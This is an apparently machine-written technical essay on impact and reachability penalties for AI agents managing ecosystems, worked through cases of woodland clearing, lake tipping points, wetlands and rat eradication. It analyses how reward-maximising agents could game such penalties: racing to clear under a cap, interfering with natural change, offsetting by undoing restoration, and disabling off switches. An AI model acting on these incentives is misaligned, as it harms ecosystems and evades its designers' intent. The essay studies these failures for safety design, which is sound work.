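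The penalty can work even less well when agents predict what their neighbours will do. Suppose 40 parcels are standing and two agents each plan to clear 11 this year. Either agent's clearing alone would leave 29 parcels, too few for the bird to survive. Each agent correctly predicts that the bird will die out whether or not it clears its own parcels, so neither receives a penalty for the extinction. If each planned to clear six instead, either one could save the bird by holding back, so both would receive the full penalty for a single extinction.

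Agents that don't know about each other do no better, even though they don't face this puzzle. If eight agents each clear nine of 100 parcels, 28 remain. But if each agent's model covers only its own clearing, each predicts that 91 will remain.

Small actions can also be too small to count. Thomas and colleagues left out clearings under 20 hectares because the law exempts so many of them that they couldn't tell which ones needed assessment. In Queensland, those small clearings made up 37% of the total. An agent's penalty also needs some tolerance for ordinary variation, and whether small losses escape it depends on what the wood is compared with. If differences of up to two parcels from the previous year go unpenalized, the agent can clear two parcels a year and finish the wood in 50 years without a penalty. If the comparison is with the original wood, the agent uses up the same allowance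 in the first year.

### Counting from a fixed date

The obvious remedy is for the designer to keep a running total of habitat loss, measured against the amount that existed on a fixed date. The tolerance then no longer resets each year, and the total includes the neighbours' clearings. The total has to count standing habitat, because one based on whether the old wood is still reachable would stay at 0.55 while the agent cleared the other 69 parcels.

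Penalizing the agent for total habitat loss from all causes gives it a reason to interfere with storms and with its neighbours' clearing. If the total covers only the agent's own clearing, the penalty again leaves out the neighbours' losses. The best compromise is probably to set the penalty rate by the total loss from all causes, but apply it only to the loss the agent adds.

### A penalty that steepens

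A rising rate also solves the problem of the agent that clears either everything or nothing. Let $h$ be the number of parcels standing, whoever cleared the rest, and let the penalty for clearing one more be

$$\ln\frac{h}{h-1},$$

which is roughly $1/h$. The first clearing costs 0.010 and the seventy-first 0.034. With $\beta = 150$, a clearing costs less than 3 while more than 50 parcels are standing and more than 3 after that, so the agent stops at 50. The designer doesn't have to know the bird's threshold, only that it lies well below 50.

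The value-difference form can express this penalty with a list of goals such as "at least 100 parcels standing" and "at least 99", and so on down, giving more weight to the lower numbers. Each goal would have to concern the wood as it is now, because regrowth would otherwise keep every goal attainable however much the agent clears.

The penalty still has two weaknesses. First, an agent is penalised more if others have already cleared land. If its neighbours have cleared forty parcels, its first clearing incurs a penalty of 2.5, whereas the first neighbour to clear a parcel would have incurred 1.5. This may be unfair, but it is ecologically right, since the later clearing endangers the bird more. The more serious weakness is that a high enough reward outweighs the penalty. If the price of wheat doubles and each parcel earns 6, the same agent stops only when 25 parcels are left, which is too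 few for the bird to survive.

### A cap on the whole landscape

A cap limits clearing no matter how much reward each parcel earns. It also avoids the omelette problem of an outright ban, because it still allows some clearing, in this case up to 50 parcels. Leaving 50 parcels instead of exactly 30 sacrifices 60 units of crop reward in return for a margin of 20 parcels.

The Northern Territory of Australia has tried something similar in the catchment of the Daly River, which covers about 5.2 million hectares. Under guidelines from 2010, landholders may clear at most 70% of a property, 40% of a sub-catchment, 30% of a vegetation type and 20% of the whole catchment. They also may not clear buffer zones along rivers and around wetlands and rainforest. Because landholders had so far cleared only 5.4% of the catchment, Adams and Pressey (2014), in *Uncertainties around the Implementation of a Clearing-Control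 Policy in a Unique Catchment*, simulated the effects of these caps.

Adams and Pressey ran each scenario 100 times. Clearing ended at about 20% of the catchment with the caps and 38% without them. The simulated landholders had to obey the caps, so the 20% figure is little evidence of whether real people would comply. The order of clearing strongly affected who got a share of the allowance. It went to about 19 properties when the largest ones outside Aboriginal ownership cleared first, and to about 228 when the smallest did. In both cases, landholders on Aboriginal land, which makes up about a quarter of the land available, cleared nothing because no allowance was left when their turn came. When clearing was directed to the most suitable land, Aboriginal properties got 21% of the clearing. Adams and Pressey suggest reserving part of the allowance for them in advance.

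Adams and Pressey chose the order of clearing themselves, so they didn't test whether a cap makes agents race to clear land. It very likely would if the agents were AIs that maximise reward, because an agent that expects others to use up the allowance gains by clearing early, even if it has no immediate use for the land. Fixed shares would remove that incentive, but someone would have to set them.

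The Daly caps also show how crude a percentage can be. The same 30% cap applies to every vegetation type, although some types are rarer outside the catchment. The 40% cap on sub-catchments would hardly constrain clearing, because most sub-catchments ended up about 42% cleared or less even without the guidelines. One sub-catchment, Green Ant Creek, was already 60% cleared. Because the caps were guidelines and not law, a new government could drop them.

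### A ledger that agents share

A cap or a rising rate works for several agents only if they all use the same count. Every agent must therefore record each clearing in a shared ledger before carrying it out. Otherwise, two agents could each see 51 parcels standing, each conclude that one more clearing is allowed, and together leave 49.

The ledger also resolves the case of the two agents that each plan to clear 11 of the last 40 parcels. The first to enter its plan lowers the recorded number to 29 and receives the whole penalty for the bird. The second receives no penalty for the bird, because the ledger already shows it as lost. Because the entries are in order, the penalties add up across agents as they did for a single agent, so one extinction is penalized exactly once.

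Making the ledger complete is the hard part, because it has to include fires as well as clearing by people who have no AI agent and don't want to report anything. Australia's experience is discouraging because people referred so little of their clearing, even where the law appeared to require it. Thomas and colleagues cite a survey in which a quarter of farmers had never heard of the national Act.

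Satellites can fill some of the gaps. The Queensland government maps the loss of woody vegetation every year, and specialists check the results by hand. The Northern Territory and Western Australia have no equivalent, so Thomas and colleagues started from a national dataset and checked each apparent clearing against detailed images. They kept only the cases they were sure of, which were 122 of 924 candidates in the Northern Territory and one of 577 in Western Australia. The 122 confirmed clearings covered 9,481 hectares. Over the same period, the Northern Territory authorities had approved just over 100,000 hectares of clearing, though landholders may not have cleared all of it.

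## Does a reachability penalty prevent ecosystem collapse at a tipping point?

In the woodland example so far, the trees grow back once the agent stops clearing them. Some ecosystems show little change for years as pressure grows, then switch abruptly to another state and stay there even when the pressure eases. The level of pressure that triggers the switch is called a tipping point. An agent could cross a tipping point with an action no bigger than the hundreds before it.

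Shallow lakes are the standard example. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes two self-sustaining states. In a clear lake, underwater plants hold down the sediment, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, the plants get too little light to grow. Waves and feeding fish stir up the bare sediment, and the fish eat so many of the tiny animals that algae bloom.

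Phosphorus from farms and sewage can turn a clear lake murky. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Mechanism Model for Ecosystem Hysteresis*, estimate that Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands loses its plants when phosphorus rises to 0.23 milligrams per litre, but regains them only when it falls to 0.07. This failure to recover when the pressure returns to its old level is called hysteresis. Between the two thresholds, the lake can be either clear or murky, depending on its history. A lake model in *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* suggests that in this range, a strong disturbance such as mowing the water plants can flip a lake without any change in nutrients.

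Hao and colleagues fit such cases with a single equation,

$$x = \frac{Y - C_0}{C_1 - Y}\; e^{K/Y}$$

where $x$ is the pressure, $Y$ is the state of the ecosystem, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ are the limits between which $Y$ can vary. As $Y$ increases, the fraction rises and the exponential falls. If $K$ is small, the fraction dominates and each level of pressure corresponds to one state. Above a critical value of $K$ (6.33 in the paper's standard version), the curve folds back on itself, so the same pressure can correspond to more than one state. A larger $K$ means a wider gap between the two thresholds. In a 30-year grassland experiment, researchers added nitrogen for 10 years and then stopped for 20. The fitted $K$ implied that stopping was not enough to restore the original plant diversity without much more time or active restoration.

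The equation describes the net result of an ecosystem's feedbacks without simulating them, so a good fit doesn't prove that two stable states exist. Researchers disagree about such states even for lakes. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) concluded that alternative equilibria do not help to explain long-term patterns in chlorophyll, a measure of algae, in shallow lakes. A designer should therefore check for hysteresis in the particular lake.

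A collapse in Colorado shows how the mechanism can work on land. *Rapid riparian ecosystem decline in Rocky Mountain National Park* (Cooper, Schweiger and colleagues, 2025) describes a valley where beavers ate willows and built dams with them. The dams kept the ground wet and created the bare, damp sediment that willow seeds need. Elk browsed the willows heavily, as did moose, which the state had introduced nearby in the late 1970s. Tall willows covered 283 hectares in 1999 and 7 in 2019. The beavers left, their dams eroded, and grassland replaced much of the willow.

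Cooper and colleagues conclude that the valley can't recover for decades without human help. The valley isn't a clean test of hysteresis, because moose still browse there and summers have become warmer and drier. But where fences kept the animals out from 2011, median willow height rose from about 46 to 199 centimetres in ten years, so the climate still suits willows. Fencing alone would not bring beavers back across the valley, because the river no longer floods most of the land beside it.

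If an agent's model predicts that fences and artificial dams would restore the valley in 20 years, the unreachability penalty for the collapse is only 0.18 with a discount factor of 0.99 per year. But Cooper and colleagues consider fencing feasible only in limited areas.

### The long way back to clear water

The thresholds for Lake Veluwe let us calculate how a penalty treats hysteresis. Suppose an agent sets fertiliser use around the lake and can raise or lower phosphorus by 0.01 milligrams per litre each year. If the agent does nothing, phosphorus stays constant.

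Raising phosphorus from 0.20 to 0.21 leaves the lake clear, and the agent could undo the change in a year, so the unreachability penalty is 0.01 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$. Raising phosphorus from 0.22 to 0.23 turns the lake murky. To return to a clear lake at 0.22, the agent would have to lower phosphorus to 0.07 over 16 years and then raise it again over 15, so the penalty is $1 - 0.99^{31}$, or about 0.27.

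A discounted penalty counts hysteresis as extra recovery time, and it rises 27-fold at the tipping point. Without a discount, the penalty is 0 on both sides of the tipping point. Oddly, part of the 0.27 comes from the 15 years spent putting phosphorus back into a lake that has already cleared. If the designer's goal is simply "clear water", crossing the threshold scores 0.15 and every earlier rise in phosphorus scores 0.

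If each rise earns the agent 1 unit of reward, $\beta$ is 10, and the agent weighs one rise at a time, it stops at 0.22. This leaves no margin, as with the 30 parcels left for the bird, so one wet year could wash in enough phosphorus to tip the lake.

### A model with two states

*When optimization for governing human-environment tipping elements is neither sustainable nor safe* (Barfuss, Donges and colleagues, 2018) reduces the problem to a Markov decision process with two states, prosperous and degraded. At each step the agent puts either low or high pressure on its environment. In the prosperous state, low pressure earns a reward $r_l$ and carries no risk of collapse. High pressure earns $r_h$, which is usually larger, but with probability $\delta$ the environment collapses into the degraded state and the agent earns nothing that step. (Here $\delta$ is a probability, not the distance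 between states used earlier.) The agent earns nothing in the degraded state, and the environment recovers only under low pressure, with probability $\rho$ per step.

The paper compares two policies. The *cautious* policy always applies low pressure. The *risky* policy applies high pressure while the environment is prosperous and low pressure after a collapse. Barfuss and colleagues judge each policy by three criteria:

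- A policy is *optimal* if, from every state, its expected discounted reward is at least as high as that of any other policy.
- It is *sustainable* if every state it eventually visits has a value of at least $r_{\min}$, a minimum that people choose. The value of a state here is a weighted average of the rewards that follow from it, so it reflects future prospects as well as present income.
- It is *safe* if every state it eventually visits is the prosperous one.

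Starting from prosperity, the cautious policy has a value of $r_l$ and the risky policy has a value of

$$r_h\,\frac{(1-\delta)\,(1-(1-\rho)\gamma)}{1-(1-\delta-\rho)\gamma}.$$

With $\rho = 0.2$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_l$ at half of $r_h$, the risky policy is optimal whenever the chance of collapse is below about 15% per step. It is never safe, because it eventually leads to collapse. It can still be sustainable if collapses are rare and the agent is farsighted, because prospects are then good enough even in the degraded state. The cautious policy is always safe, but it is unsustainable if $r_l$ is less than $r_{\min}$, for example if the catch that is certain to spare the fish is too small for a fishing village to live on.

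In the model, a policy can meet any combination of the three criteria (optimal, sustainable and safe), including all or none. Barfuss and colleagues varied every parameter evenly between 0 and 1 and found that policies met either all three criteria or none in about 45% of the parameter space. In the rest, the most common result was a policy that was optimal but neither sustainable nor safe. This conflict persists even when the agent doesn't discount the future, so impatience isn't its only cause. The 45% figure describes the model's parameter space, though, and real ecosystems may cluster in one part of it.

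The paper also makes rough estimates for real systems. For farmland, which it assumes degrades in about 100 years and recovers in about 300, the optimal policy is very likely the risky one, which is neither sustainable nor safe. For fisheries, which it assumes collapse in about 20 years and recover in about 50, the answer depends on the other parameters. The climate lies near the boundary between agreement and conflict.

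### The penalty for collapse

Barfuss and colleagues did not study impact penalties, but the formula of Krakovna and colleagues is easy to apply to their model. After a collapse, the best way to return to prosperity is to keep the pressure low. Each step either succeeds, with probability $\rho$, or leaves the agent where it was. The reachability $R$ of the prosperous state therefore satisfies

$$R = \gamma_r\big(\rho \cdot 1 + (1-\rho)R\big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad R = \frac{\rho\gamma_r}{1-(1-\rho)\gamma_r}.$$

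The unreachability penalty for a collapse is

$$1 - R = \frac{1-\gamma_r}{1-(1-\rho)\gamma_r}.$$

With no discount, the numerator is 0, so the penalty is 0 for any $\rho$ above 0. An agent that keeps trying is certain to succeed eventually, so even a collapse with a one in 10,000 chance of recovery per year counts as completely reversible. The table uses the paper's recovery times and treats each step as a year.

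| Average time before recovery | $\rho$ | No discount | 0.999 a year | 0.99 a year | 0.9 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years (the paper's illustration) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 50 years (fishery) | 0.020 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| 300 years (farmland) | 0.0033 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| Never recovers | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a discount, the penalty puts these collapses in a sensible order. To find out whether it changes the agent's behaviour, treat low pressure as doing nothing and apply the penalty once, at the moment of collapse. The cautious policy becomes the better one when the scaled penalty exceeds

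$$\frac{1}{\delta}\left[(1-\delta)\,r_h - r_l\left(1+\frac{\delta\gamma}{1-(1-\rho)\gamma}\right)\right].$$

Let $r_h$ be 1, $r_l$ be 0.5 and $\gamma$ be 0.99. If the yearly chance of collapse is 5% and $\rho$ is 0.2, the threshold is about 6.6. To reach it, the designer needs a $\beta$ of at least 138 when $\gamma_r = 0.99$, but only 19 when $\gamma_r = 0.9$. With no discount, no value of $\beta$ works. For the farmland, which recovers far more slowly, a $\beta$ of 17 is enough when $\gamma_r = 0.99$.

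A designer who sets $\beta$ to 20 and $\gamma_r$ to 0.99 would therefore protect the farmland but not the ecosystem that recovers quickly. The agent would repeatedly make that ecosystem collapse, and it would be degraded about a fifth of the time. This might be tolerable for a hay meadow, but not if the meadow has rare insects that can't survive a single bad year.

The formula also overestimates how easily a lake with hysteresis recovers, because it assumes that the chance of recovery is the same every year. In Lake Veluwe, that chance would be close to 0 until phosphorus fell to 0.07, no matter how long the agent waited at 0.15. An agent that learned an average $\rho$ from lakes that had recovered would underestimate the penalty for a lake where nobody had reduced the phosphorus.

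### Staying within limits

Control theorists handle such systems differently. They choose a set of acceptable states and look for policies that keep the system within it. *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* (Kittel, Koch et al., 2017) uses two concepts from this work. The *capture basin* of a target is the set of states from which some policy can bring the system to the target in finite time. The *viability kernel* is the set of states from which some policy can keep the system acceptable indefinitely.

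Undiscounted reachability corresponds closely to the capture basin. In the two-state model, the degraded state is in the capture basin of prosperity whenever $\rho$ is above 0, so the penalty is 0. But the state is outside the viability kernel because it isn't acceptable. A penalty based on the kernel would apply to the collapse however quickly the ecosystem might recover.

An acceptable state can also lie outside the kernel. Suppose phosphorus already stored in the soil will raise the lake's concentration by 0.01 a year for the next five years, whatever the agent does. A clear lake at 0.18 will reach 0.23 and turn murky, so it is already outside the kernel. To keep the lake inside it, the agent has to stop at 0.17. An inaction rollout would also predict the switch, but would discount it because it is delayed.

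Kittel and colleagues also sort states by how much management they need, in a scheme called the Topology of Sustainable Management. In a *shelter*, the system stays acceptable with no management. In a *backwater*, managers can keep it acceptable, but only by continuing indefinitely, because no shelter is within reach. From a *trench*, it can never become acceptable again. A willow stand that survives only behind a permanent fence would be in a backwater. A record of which species are present might show no difference between this stand and one that survives unaided, even though the fenced stand depends on somebody paying for repairs.

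The scheme also includes what Kittel and colleagues call the lake dilemma, in which the only route from an acceptable state to a shelter passes through unacceptable ones. Managers can accept a bad period to reach lasting safety, or avoid it and manage forever. They could face this choice when deciding whether to let an overgrown forest burn or keep suppressing every fire. A strict limit rules out the burn, while a reachability penalty may permit it, depending on the discount and $\beta$. Neither rule justifies choosing one future over the other.

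Unlike a penalty with an inaction baseline, viability also requires the agent to act when doing nothing would lead to collapse. If runoff from other people's farms is pushing the lake towards 0.23, an agent required to keep the lake clear has to reduce the phosphorus if it can.

### A limit or a price

Krakovna and colleagues chose a penalty over a constraint so that an agent could still take irreversible actions its task requires, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. But a penalty can also enforce a constraint if it applies to leaving the acceptable set and is large enough. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) shows that any large enough penalty for failure leads to policies that are both safe and optimal within the safe set.

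How high the penalty has to be depends on the risk of collapse. In the two-state example with $\rho = 0.2$, the scaled penalty has to exceed 6.6 when the yearly chance of collapse is 5%, but about 500 when it is 0.1%. Under any fixed penalty, an agent will accept small enough risks. A strict limit would make the agent give up half its income to avoid a 0.1% yearly risk to an ecosystem that usually recovers within a few years, which seems excessive. The strict limit is easier to defend if recovery is very unlikely.

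A limit also has to allow some risk of collapse. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025), which applies these ideas to reinforcement learning, defines the kernel as the states from which an agent can avoid failure with probability 1. A big enough storm could tip almost any lake, so the kernel of a real lake might be empty under this definition. The designer would have to decide how much risk to accept each year.

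Finding the kernel is difficult too. *Safe Value Functions* notes that it is rarely known accurately, and the usual algorithms divide the state space into small cells, which becomes impractical with more than a few variables. The designer must also decide which states are acceptable. For a lake, though, "the water stays clear" is a short instruction that protects many species without anyone having to list them.

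### Agents that learned to manage collapse

Researchers have trained reinforcement learning agents on simulated tipping points since at least 2019. The early experiments used small models and algorithms that are now dated, but they show how the choice of reward affects an agent's margin of safety.

Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019), in *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, trained agents to keep a simplified world below a limit on atmospheric carbon and above a minimum level of economic output. Agents that received a reward of 1 for every step within these limits sometimes reached a shelter, where the world stays within the limits without further management. Other times they settled in a backwater close to the boundary, where they had to keep managing forever. Agents whose reward increased with the world's distance from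 the limits always reached the shelter after enough training. For the lake, this suggests rewarding distance from the threshold as well as clear water.

The agents also found acceptable paths that an earlier viability calculation had ruled out, probably because the calculation divided the state space too coarsely. In a larger model, they learned to act decades before their actions made a visible difference. However, ecological data contain many errors, and random errors in the agents' observations could greatly reduce their performance.

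*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions* (Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues, 2021) simulated an ecosystem whose environment deteriorates by itself. A measure of environmental stress starts at 0.19. The ecosystem collapses when stress reaches about 0.215 and recovers only when it falls to 0.165. The agent's reward rose with the ecosystem's condition and fell with conservation effort, with large efforts reducing it disproportionately more. The study compared the agent with a rule that exactly cancelled each year's deterioration.

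The rule kept the simulated ecosystems near the tipping point, and random variation eventually pushed most of them over it. The agent spent more at first to move them away from the tipping point, and after about 200 steps its average reward was higher than the rule's. When an ecosystem did collapse, the agent usually spent enough to restore it. In 3 of the 100 runs, the ecosystem deteriorated so far that the agent stopped trying to restore it.

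This agent did well because its reward included the condition of the ecosystem. An impact penalty measured against inaction would have given it no reason to intervene. In the three abandoned runs, however, the agent stopped trying to rescue the ecosystem because continuing would have lowered its total reward. A requirement to restore the ecosystem would not have allowed it to stop.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) describes simulations in which the animals learn. Learning by predators tends to stabilise the ecosystem, while learning by prey often makes populations swing and sometimes causes a collapse. A reachability penalty would have to account for these effects, and an agent whose model treats animal behaviour as fixed could miss them.

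Real landscapes can also tip one part at a time. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen (2026), in *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world*, studied a line of connected places, each in a good or bad state. In their basic model, a uniformly good landscape tips when the pressure reaches about 0.385, but where good and bad areas meet, the bad area spreads at any pressure above 0. By that logic, an agent that ruined a large enough patch at a pressure of 0.2 could start a slow collapse of a whole landscape that would have survived intact. A stepwise penalty without rollouts would count only the damage to the patch.

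According to the paper, differences between places can stop the boundary from moving, and well-chosen local changes can prevent the collapse, reverse it or confine it to part of the landscape.

### When nobody knows the threshold

In the lake example, the agent stopped at 0.22 because it knew the lake would tip at 0.23. Suppose instead the agent knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any of the ten values from 0.21 to 0.30. The lake is clear at 0.20 and still recovers at 0.07. Each rise earns 1 unit, and $\beta$ is 10.

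The first rise has a 10% chance of tipping the lake, for an expected penalty of about 0.33, so the agent goes ahead. If the lake stays clear, the next rise has a one-in-nine chance of tipping it, and the chance keeps growing with each further rise. The expected penalty doesn't exceed the reward until the eighth rise, so the agent is willing to raise phosphorus seven times, which gives the lake a 70% chance of tipping. An agent that plans several rises ahead may go further, because once the lake is murky, each extra rise adds a penalty of only 0.1.

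Raising $\beta$ to 50 would stop this agent at 0.20, but it would no longer stop there if the reward for each rise doubled. A hard limit at 0.20, like the cap on clearing, would hold at any reward. Barfuss and colleagues note that people who define a "safe operating space" usually set such a limit at the low end of the range where the threshold might lie.

Economists disagree about whether the risk of collapse makes the best harvesting policy more cautious. According to *Renewable Natural Resources, Regime Shift and Hysteresis* (2025), the whole ecosystem collapses in a 1988 model by William Reed, and the best policy can be to harvest either less or more than without that risk. In a 2011 model by Stephen Polasky and colleagues, the resource only becomes less productive, and the best policy is always more cautious. Harvesting more can make sense for a pure optimiser because a fish stock that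 may vanish anyway is worth less as an investment. It is therefore risky to rely on self-interest to keep an agent away from a tipping point.

A single number may also be the wrong kind of limit. *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems* (2025) recommends thinking of tipping lines instead of points, because several pressures act together. A lake might tolerate 0.20 in a cool decade but not in a warm one. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping points and cascading transitions*, add that some systems tip because a pressure changes too quickly, even if it never reaches the usual threshold. To prevent that kind of collapse, an agent would also need a limit on how quickly the pressure changes.

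### Early-warning signals

Some systems give statistical signs that a threshold is near. Fang and colleagues explain the best-known one, critical slowing down. After a small disturbance, the remaining deviation shrinks by a factor of $e^{\lambda}$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is negative. As the threshold approaches, $\lambda$ rises towards 0 and recovery slows. Each year then resembles the last more closely, and random shocks accumulate. The correlation between successive observations is about $e^{\lambda}$, and the variance is

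$$\frac{\sigma^2}{1-e^{2\lambda}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size of the shocks. If $\lambda$ rises from −0.5 to −0.05, the correlation increases from 0.61 to 0.95 and the variance grows almost sevenfold. An agent can measure both without knowing where the threshold is.

Theory suggests that early-warning signals should work especially well in shallow lakes, and some evidence supports this. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* reports that when researchers gradually added predatory fish to a Wisconsin lake, variance and autocorrelation increased before its food web changed. Sediment from another lake showed that it had flickered between clear and murky conditions years before it finally switched. But O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) found that early-warning signals are of limited use on real lake data. The Wisconsin researchers changed their lake slowly and deliberately, and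 the method is better suited to those conditions than to ordinary monitoring.

The signals may fail elsewhere, partly because they require long, detailed and unbroken records, as Fang and colleagues point out. The usual signals also depend on a system approaching its threshold slowly, so they can miss a collapse caused by a sudden shock or rapid change. They can also give false alarms, because variance can rise in a healthy ecosystem that is connected to a failing one. An agent should therefore treat a signal as a reason to stop, but shouldn't conclude that it is safe to continue just because there is no signal.

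In *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that early-warning signals classify a system as near a tipping point or not, without telling managers what to do. A reachability penalty could provide some of this guidance, because its discount depends on how long recovery takes. The agent could simulate a standard disturbance, such as one bad storm, and calculate how long the lake would take to lose 95% of the resulting deviation. With yearly steps, this takes about 6 years at $\lambda = -0.5$ and 60 at $\lambda = -0.05$. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the reachability of a recovered lake falls from 0.94 to 0.55, so an agent that slowed the lake's recovery this much would receive a penalty of 0.39 while the water was still clear. However, the agent would need a good estimate of $\lambda$, and the most direct way to get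 one is to disturb the lake and watch it recover.

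## Does the penalty punish natural change or ecological repair?

Penalties can miss extinctions, slow clearing and collapse. They can also fall on an agent that has done no harm or has done some good. Whether they do depends largely on the baseline, because ecosystems change by themselves and the baseline determines which of those changes count against the agent.

### Fires, geese and ponds

Suppose lightning burns one of the 100 parcels of old woodland. With the starting state baseline and a discount factor of 0.99 a year, the unreachability penalty jumps to 0.55, then shrinks to zero as the parcel regrows over 80 years. The yearly penalties add up to about 25, or 250 when multiplied by $\beta = 10$, before any discount on later rewards. The agent would give up a lot of crop reward to put the fire out, even if some of the woodland's species need burnt ground.

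Migration can have the same effect. If geese leave a marsh for 180 days and the agent can only wait for them to return, a discount factor of 0.99 per day produces a penalty of 0.84 on the day they leave, so the agent gains by netting the geese to keep them there. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, the penalty is only 0.005.

Krakovna and colleagues defined this problem formally in 2020. An auxiliary reward creates an incentive to interfere if an agent with no task could score higher by departing from the default course of action than by following it. Their simplest example has two states, and we can read it as a pond that will silt up into a marsh unless the agent dredges it. Nobody can turn the marsh back into a pond. An agent that receives a reward just for keeping future tasks achievable, with no comparison to the default, will dredge whenever

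$$F(\text{pond}) > (1-\gamma)\,F(\text{marsh})$$

where $F$ is the probability that people will later ask for that state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent lets the pond silt up only if people are at least 100 times as likely to want the marsh. The pond has this advantage because it can still become a marsh later.

### The rescued wetland

The inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere with natural change, since the fire, the geese and the silt also appear in the world where the agent did nothing. But it can encourage offsetting, where the agent undoes its own work to return to the baseline. Suppose a blocked channel is starving a wetland of water, and the agent earns 50 units for clearing it. Without the agent, the site would by now be dry ground. The agent could produce that dry ground in two years by blocking the channel again, so the unreachability penalty is about 0.02, or 0.2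 a year at $\beta = 10$. If the agent discounts rewards at 0.99 a year, those penalties are worth almost 20 units today. After collecting the 50 units, the agent therefore gains by blocking the channel again and letting the wetland die, as long as blocking it reduces the agent's reward by less than the penalties would.

A reward of slightly more than 0.2 for every year the wetland survives would prevent this. But if the penalty counts gains in reachability as well as losses, it could be several units a year for a living wetland, because many states can be reached from a wetland that can't be reached from dry ground. The yearly reward would then have to be much larger, and might also outweigh the penalty for real damage. In the 2018 Vase experiment, every penalty that counted both gains and losses led to offsetting under the inaction baseline.

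Lindner and colleagues suggest a more selective remedy based on a causal graph, a diagram of what causes what. The agent may undo anything except what follows from reaching its goal. It would have to leave the returning frogs alone, but could repair the track that its digger made. They do not settle how to do this for tasks that have no single goal, which include most land management.

The stepwise inaction baseline avoids both interference and offsetting, but it gives the agent no reason to stop a decline already under way. If nobody asks the agent to clear the channel, it incurs no penalty for letting the wetland dry out.

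Krakovna and colleagues defend this feature, which the full inaction baseline shares. They argue that the default may turn out badly, but the agent didn't cause it, so the result is not a side effect. That seems right for a storm but less satisfactory for the remaining native grasslands of Victoria, Australia. Bull, Gordon and colleagues (2014) explain in *Importance of Baseline Specification in Evaluating Conservation Interventions* that these grasslands would keep declining even if all further human activity stopped, partly because of invasive species. An agent that left them alone would incur no penalty as they disappeared.

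### Doing nothing with a dam

The meaning of "doing nothing" is clear in the grasslands, but often unclear where people already manage the land. When doing nothing would be disastrous, the penalty can also miss smaller harms. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent driving on a winding road incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash.

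Suppose an agent controls a dam, and the fish downstream need a flow of 5 cubic metres per second. The flow is now 6, and the agent is considering cutting it to 3.

| What "doing nothing" means | Flow in the comparison | Penalty for losing the fish |
|---|---|---|
| The gates close | 0 | None |
| The gates stay where they are | 6 | Full |
| The human manager's schedule continues | 6 | Full |
| The same, but the manager would release 4 this year | 4 | None |

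If the noop means switching the agent off, a dam's default could be whatever the gates do in a power cut, so the fish's protection would depend on a decision an engineer made for other reasons. Keeping the gates where they are works well in this example but could cause a flood in a storm. Grazing has the same difficulty, because cattle that nobody moves will strip a paddock, but removing them may let scrub take over a meadow.

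The human manager's schedule seems the most sensible default, but using it requires a model of the manager, and the agent isn't penalized for any harm the manager would have done anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* describes a related proposal by Kosoy that measures against the expected performance of an agent that always delegates to a human.

Whoever defines the default has some control over the penalty. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which is about pricing the side effects of AI agents, fixes the default action by contract, so the operator can't choose the default with the smallest charge after seeing the charge. The default for a dam would also need to be fixed before the operator sees the penalty.

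### The rats of Palmyra

Some of the best conservation work is meant to be permanent. *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories* reports more than 1,500 successful eradications of invasive mammals on over 960 islands. One of the best-documented eradications took place on Palmyra, a Pacific atoll with 235 hectares of land, where black rats probably arrived during the Second World War. In June 2011, conservation workers began spreading poison bait, which killed all of the roughly 40,000 rats.

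Wolf, Young and colleagues (2018), in *Invasive rat eradication strongly impacts plant recruitment on a tropical atoll*, counted seedlings before and after rats were eradicated. In 2007 they found no seedlings of *Pisonia grandis*, a native tree in which seabirds nest, on any of 55 survey strips. One month after the eradication they found an average of 12.5 per strip. Part of the increase came from an unusually heavy seed crop unrelated to the rats. Later counts were lower, but *Pisonia* seedlings appeared in every later survey, and five of the six native tree species studied produced more seedlings than before.

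The atoll also lost species. *Local extinction of the Asian tiger mosquito (Aedes albopictus) following rat eradication* (Lafferty, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018) reports that two years of intensive trapping caught none of these mosquitoes. They probably died out because they had depended on rat blood. A stomach worm that lives in rodents must have disappeared too.

To see how a penalty would treat this, we can give it four equally weighted goals: rats present, tiger mosquitoes present, stomach worms present and a native tree present. Only for the arithmetic, we assume that the tree would die out in 50 years if the rats stayed. The table uses inaction rollouts and discount factors of 0.99 a year.

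| Penalty for the eradication | Only losses count | Every change counts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't bring the rats, mosquitoes and worms back | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| The agent could bring them back within a year | 0.01 | 0.16 |

If the penalty counts every change, saving the tree by eradicating the rats increases it. If the agent could restock the atoll with rats, saving the tree would account for nearly all of the penalty. Counting only losses is clearly better here, although the designer must still deal with agents that disable their off switches.

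More strangely, the penalty differs between the rows because it depends on whether the agent has access to a boat. Rats are common elsewhere, so an agent with a boat could undo the eradication by bringing some back, and a penalty on losses would be very small. Without a boat, the agent would be penalized for the same eradication as if it had caused three extinctions.

### Can β let the eradication through?

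Defenders of impact penalties can reply that $\beta$ is meant for such cases, as in the omelette example. With a penalty of 0.75 and $\beta = 10$, the agent carries out the eradication if doing so earns more than 7.5 units of reward.

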